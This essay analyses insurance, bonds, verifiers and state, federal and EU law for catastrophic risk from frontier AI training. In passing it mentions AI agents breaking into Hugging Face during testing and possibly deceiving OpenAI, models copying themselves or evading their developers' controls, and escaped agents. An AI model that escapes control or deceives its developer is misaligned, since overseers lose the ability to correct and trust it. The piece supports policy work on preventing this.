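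Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of concluding that it is important to investors. Trout and colleagues want a comparable duty for severe AI incidents, but a duty that applied only to listed companies would miss developers that are still private. Catastrophe bonds usually go only to large institutions, so the SEC does not review the sale documents beforehand, although its fraud rules still apply. The SEC does not judge whether a bond is a good investment, and it lacks the expertise to assess whether a training run is safe.

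### AI regulators

CAISI has technical staff but little legal authority. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, and Congress had not written it into law as of June (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). An executive order that month set up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute can publish worrying results, but it also depends on developers' cooperation because it has no power to demand access to a model or block a release.

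The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and seek fines. These powers are best suited to released models, because the EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though developers of the most capable models must also assess risks that stem from development. It is therefore unclear what the office could do about a break-in during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

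### What frontier AI laws require

None of the main frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires developers to buy insurance or post a bond. They rely mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most of their duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The table's state rows draw on Latham & Watkins' comparison, and its EU row describes the rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

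| | In force | Outside audit | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | None | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Every year | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
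| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No yearly audit, but the AI Office can evaluate a model | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. New York's bill originally required audits too, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU AI Act requires the private bodies that certify certain high-risk systems to carry liability insurance, unless their government accepts the liability.

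The state laws will give insurers less data than they might hope. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report losing control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the law had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in unless its agents had also deceived the company. Insurers most need to count near misses and small accidents like these. Illinois also exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law, so an insurer would have to get them from the developer.

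Illinois and New York ask large developers for a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes New York's version. These summaries could reveal danger before a model is released, and an insurance policy could require the developer to give the insurer a copy.

The easiest place to add an insurance duty is the disclosure statement that Illinois and New York already require. From January 2027, no large developer may develop a frontier model in Illinois without filing the statement and paying a fee. New York has a similar rule, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The fees cover administration and are not based on expected losses, but a legislature could require proof of insurance with the statement. New York is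 particularly well placed to do this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office that writes the detailed rules belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The office probably could not create an insurance duty itself, because its power to add requirements seems to concern reporting and publication.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, instead requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one, but a developer audited to a recognised standard can cite the audit in court, where it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Under an earlier version, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have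 presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make verification mandatory for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes yearly audits for a wider group of developers and continuous assessment by a licensed verifier for the largest. Verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. The summary mentions no insurance requirement. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the bill was still before a House committee in September. It will lapse in early January if the current Congress does not pass it.

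The FRONTIER Act could still help insurers, because its list of reportable incidents includes loss of control and does not appear to require an injury. It would also stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing or incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. A requirement only to carry insurance is not among the barred rules, but if a state required insurers to inspect developers, a developer could argue that this was an auditing rule.

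### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Supporters of private verifiers point to the government's lack of expertise. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, summarises approvingly. The government would set the safety goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best ways to meet them. Ball's plan for private certification is similar. He adds that a private body could pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly.

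Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, accepts that private experts may know more than officials but objects to developers paying them. If developers choose their verifiers, he expects the verifiers to compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before 2008. He would have insurers assess the risk instead, because an insurer has to pay claims if it misses a danger and loses customers to rivals if it exaggerates one.

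The earlier premium example shows what this difference could be worth. The insurer charged $21 million a year for $300 million of cover. If the developer's yearly chance of an accident really was 1%, the insurer kept the $3 million uncertainty charge after paying expected claims, expenses and its owners' required return. Suppose the insurer now demands a repair that would halve that chance, and the developer may leave rather than agree. If the developer stays at the same premium, the insurer's expected gain rises to $4.5 million, so it should demand the repair if the chance of losing the customer is below one in three. A verifier on a fixed fee gains nothing from the repair itself, so any chance of losing the customer is a reason not to raise the problem, unless the verifier fears for its reputation or licence.

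Competition also weakens the insurer's motive. If rivals forced it to pass the whole $1.5 million saving on to the developer, it would gain nothing from demanding the repair. The saving would then give the developer its own reason to make the repair, provided the insurer could verify the work. Having capital at risk gives an insurer a stronger motive than a fixed fee would, but its customers can still shop around, as cyber insurers' customers could.

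Legislators have tried to make verifiers independent by other means. California and Illinois forbid payment that depends on the result. This stops a developer from buying a pass outright, but the verifier still knows that a lenient report may win next year's contract. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could withdraw a verifier's licence, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the verifier model and where Ball is a fellow, expects the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers accountable. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the June draft of the bill had shielded verifiers from liability, which would have removed one of the few penalties for being wrong.

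Weil replies that a government able to spot a lenient verifier would already have the expertise that verifiers are supposed to supply. This is a good objection, but it partly applies to his own plan. He thinks the government could supervise insurers without understanding AI, because it would only set minimum cover and check solvency. But officials can't choose a sensible minimum without some idea of how much damage a model could do, or check an insurer's solvency without estimating how many claims one faulty model could cause. Weil also wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, which would require someone to recognise a false assessment of a disaster that has never happened.

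He is right that insurers and verifiers could hire the same experts. An insurer could also hire a verifier, who would then answer to the company that pays for mistakes. But Latham & Watkins warn that by 2028 few firms will combine skill in frontier AI safety, auditing experience and financial independence from developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

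Weil's historical examples only partly support his argument. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they paid when bad wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people a toaster might hurt are usually the ones who bought it. Victims of an escaped agent are not the developer's customers, so he looks to car insurance, where insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Car insurers can learn from many crashes every year, but insurers of frontier training would have to rely on tests and judgment, as verifiers would.

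Weil concedes that for the worst losses, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A $500 million policy would pay 0.003% of that. He would therefore keep public oversight of extreme risks. Verifiers and insurers thus differ less than his title suggests, because both need a public authority for the worst cases. Insurers would mainly improve the assessment of losses they could pay.

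The two approaches could work together, but Illinois law may make this difficult. It forbids a developer to hire an auditor that has a financial interest in the developer, and an insurer that would pay for the developer's accidents arguably has one. The rule makes sense for an auditor that owns shares in the developer, because a favorable report could raise their value. An insurer mostly has the opposite incentive, because it can lose money if it overlooks a danger. A legislature that wanted to use insurers' inspections could exempt insurers from the rule. Otherwise, a developer would need a separate auditor for the state and might have to let two sets of inspectors into its laboratory.

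Ball and Weil would both have developers reassessed as their work changes. Ball would have regulators oversee the whole company, because models now change almost weekly and a rule written for one model soon goes out of date. Weil would also cover the whole company, through yearly insurance policies, and would require a new assessment before a developer starts a new frontier training run or publishes a model's weights. An assessment just before release would come too late to address harm during training.

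### When a price cannot replace a prohibition

A price lets a developer go ahead with a training run whenever it expects to gain more than it has to pay. That is usually an advantage when the payment can compensate the victims. If the loss would be irreversible, it may be better to wait and learn more, even when the run looks worthwhile on average.

Suppose a training run would produce total benefits of $3 billion, but the model would have a 1 in 500 chance of causing an irreversible $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $2 billion. Researchers could develop a test within a year that would reliably show whether the model was dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits to $2.7 billion.

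| | Train now | Wait for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain to the world | $1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Expected gain to a developer with $50 billion in assets | $2.9 billion | $2.7 billion |

The developer trains now because it can't lose more than $50 billion. A compulsory $500 million policy would add only about $1 million to its expected cost, so it would still train now. It would wait if the government charged $2 billion now and nothing after a clean test, but to set that fee, officials would have to know that the chance of the loss was about 1 in 500. If they estimated 1 in 50,000, the fee would be $20 million and the developer would train immediately. To order a pause, officials would need only good reason to think that the loss was possible and irreversible and that a useful test was coming. Such orders would sometimes delay harmless models, and in this example each unnecessary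 delay would cost $300 million.

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a more general version of this choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator can either charge for an activity or limit its amount, but does not know exactly what it would cost firms to cut back. Let c measure how quickly that cost rises with each further cut, let b measure how quickly the harm from each extra unit of activity rises, and let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. The expected advantage of a price over a limit is

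σ²(c − b)/(2c²).

The price is better than the limit when c is larger than b, and worse when b is larger. If a fee is slightly too low, firms do too much of the activity, and where harm rises steeply, even a small excess does great harm. Harm from training could rise this way if a model became far more dangerous once it could copy itself or evade its developer's controls. Below that level of ability, a fee might work well. Weitzman's formula assumes that people can put a money value on the harm, so it understates the case for a limit when they cannot.

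The FRONTIER Act contains both ideas. Verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would have to estimate much the same expected loss as an insurer or a tax official would. The run in the example might pass, since its $3 billion value exceeds the $2 billion expected loss, even though waiting would be better.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only on new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that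 ignored a provisional order for the full 45 days could owe $450 million for one violation. That is much less than the run's $3 billion value, so the fine alone might not deter the developer, but deliberate violations would also be crimes.

A regulator that can act only when danger is imminent could act too late. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. Without that power, an insurer could partly make up for it by requiring repairs as a condition of cover, long before the danger was imminent. But the regulator would still need the power to act early on dangers that could cause losses above the policy's limit.

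A ban also depends on the regulator having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that required CAISI to evaluate models before release but did not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An overworked agency would then let through the models that took longest to understand. When the harm could be irreversible, it is safer to make the developer wait until the evaluation is finished and let a court intervene if the agency delays unreasonably. The developer must also be able to obey an order to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill mentioned in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026), would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

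### When one check weakens another

Compulsory insurance could give legislators an excuse to do less. A developer could cite its policy and its insurer's inspections as proof that it needs no public regulator, even though the policy might cover only the first few hundred million dollars of damage. Some supporters want AI insurance mainly for economic reasons, and CSIS presents it as a way to speed up AI adoption. That is a reasonable aim for chatbots and office software, but insurers in a market built for that purpose may be slow to refuse cover for a dangerous training run. Insurers could also hire scarce experts away from CAISI and similar offices by paying them more.

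Insurance may work better alongside strict supervision, as the Chinese pollution study suggested. A law that makes insurance compulsory should therefore leave the AI regulator's powers and budget unchanged and state that holding a policy is no defence against a safety order.

Public approval can also do harm by making investors and insurers less careful. Suppose investors in the $300 million catastrophe bond described earlier believe there is a 2% yearly chance of losing everything, so they expect to lose $6 million a year. If a classified government test shows that the chance is 5%, their expected loss is $15 million a year, but the coupon stays the same because they never see the result. If the government has also announced that it reviewed the model, investors may be more confident than if it had said nothing.

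Redactions create a similar problem. Illinois developers must publish their audit reports but may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as they describe what they removed and why. An insurer should insist on seeing the full report before it sets a premium. Investors who can see only the published version should ask for a higher coupon.

An approval can also lower the premium without making training safer. Under negligence law, a California developer that has had a recognised audit can more easily argue that it was careful, so its insurer can expect to pay fewer claims. The victims' expected losses don't fall unless the audit led to better precautions. Strict liability would avoid this problem.

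Securities law offers a partial remedy. A prospectus in the United States must state that the SEC has not approved the securities, and it is illegal to tell investors otherwise. SB 813 similarly requires California's agency to declare that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. People may ignore such notices. An AI regulator could help investors more by publishing which dangers it tested for, which it did not, and which version of the model it examined. Investors could then see, for example, that a model that passed a hacking test in March was not tested for biological weapons risks, and that the developer may have trained it further since.
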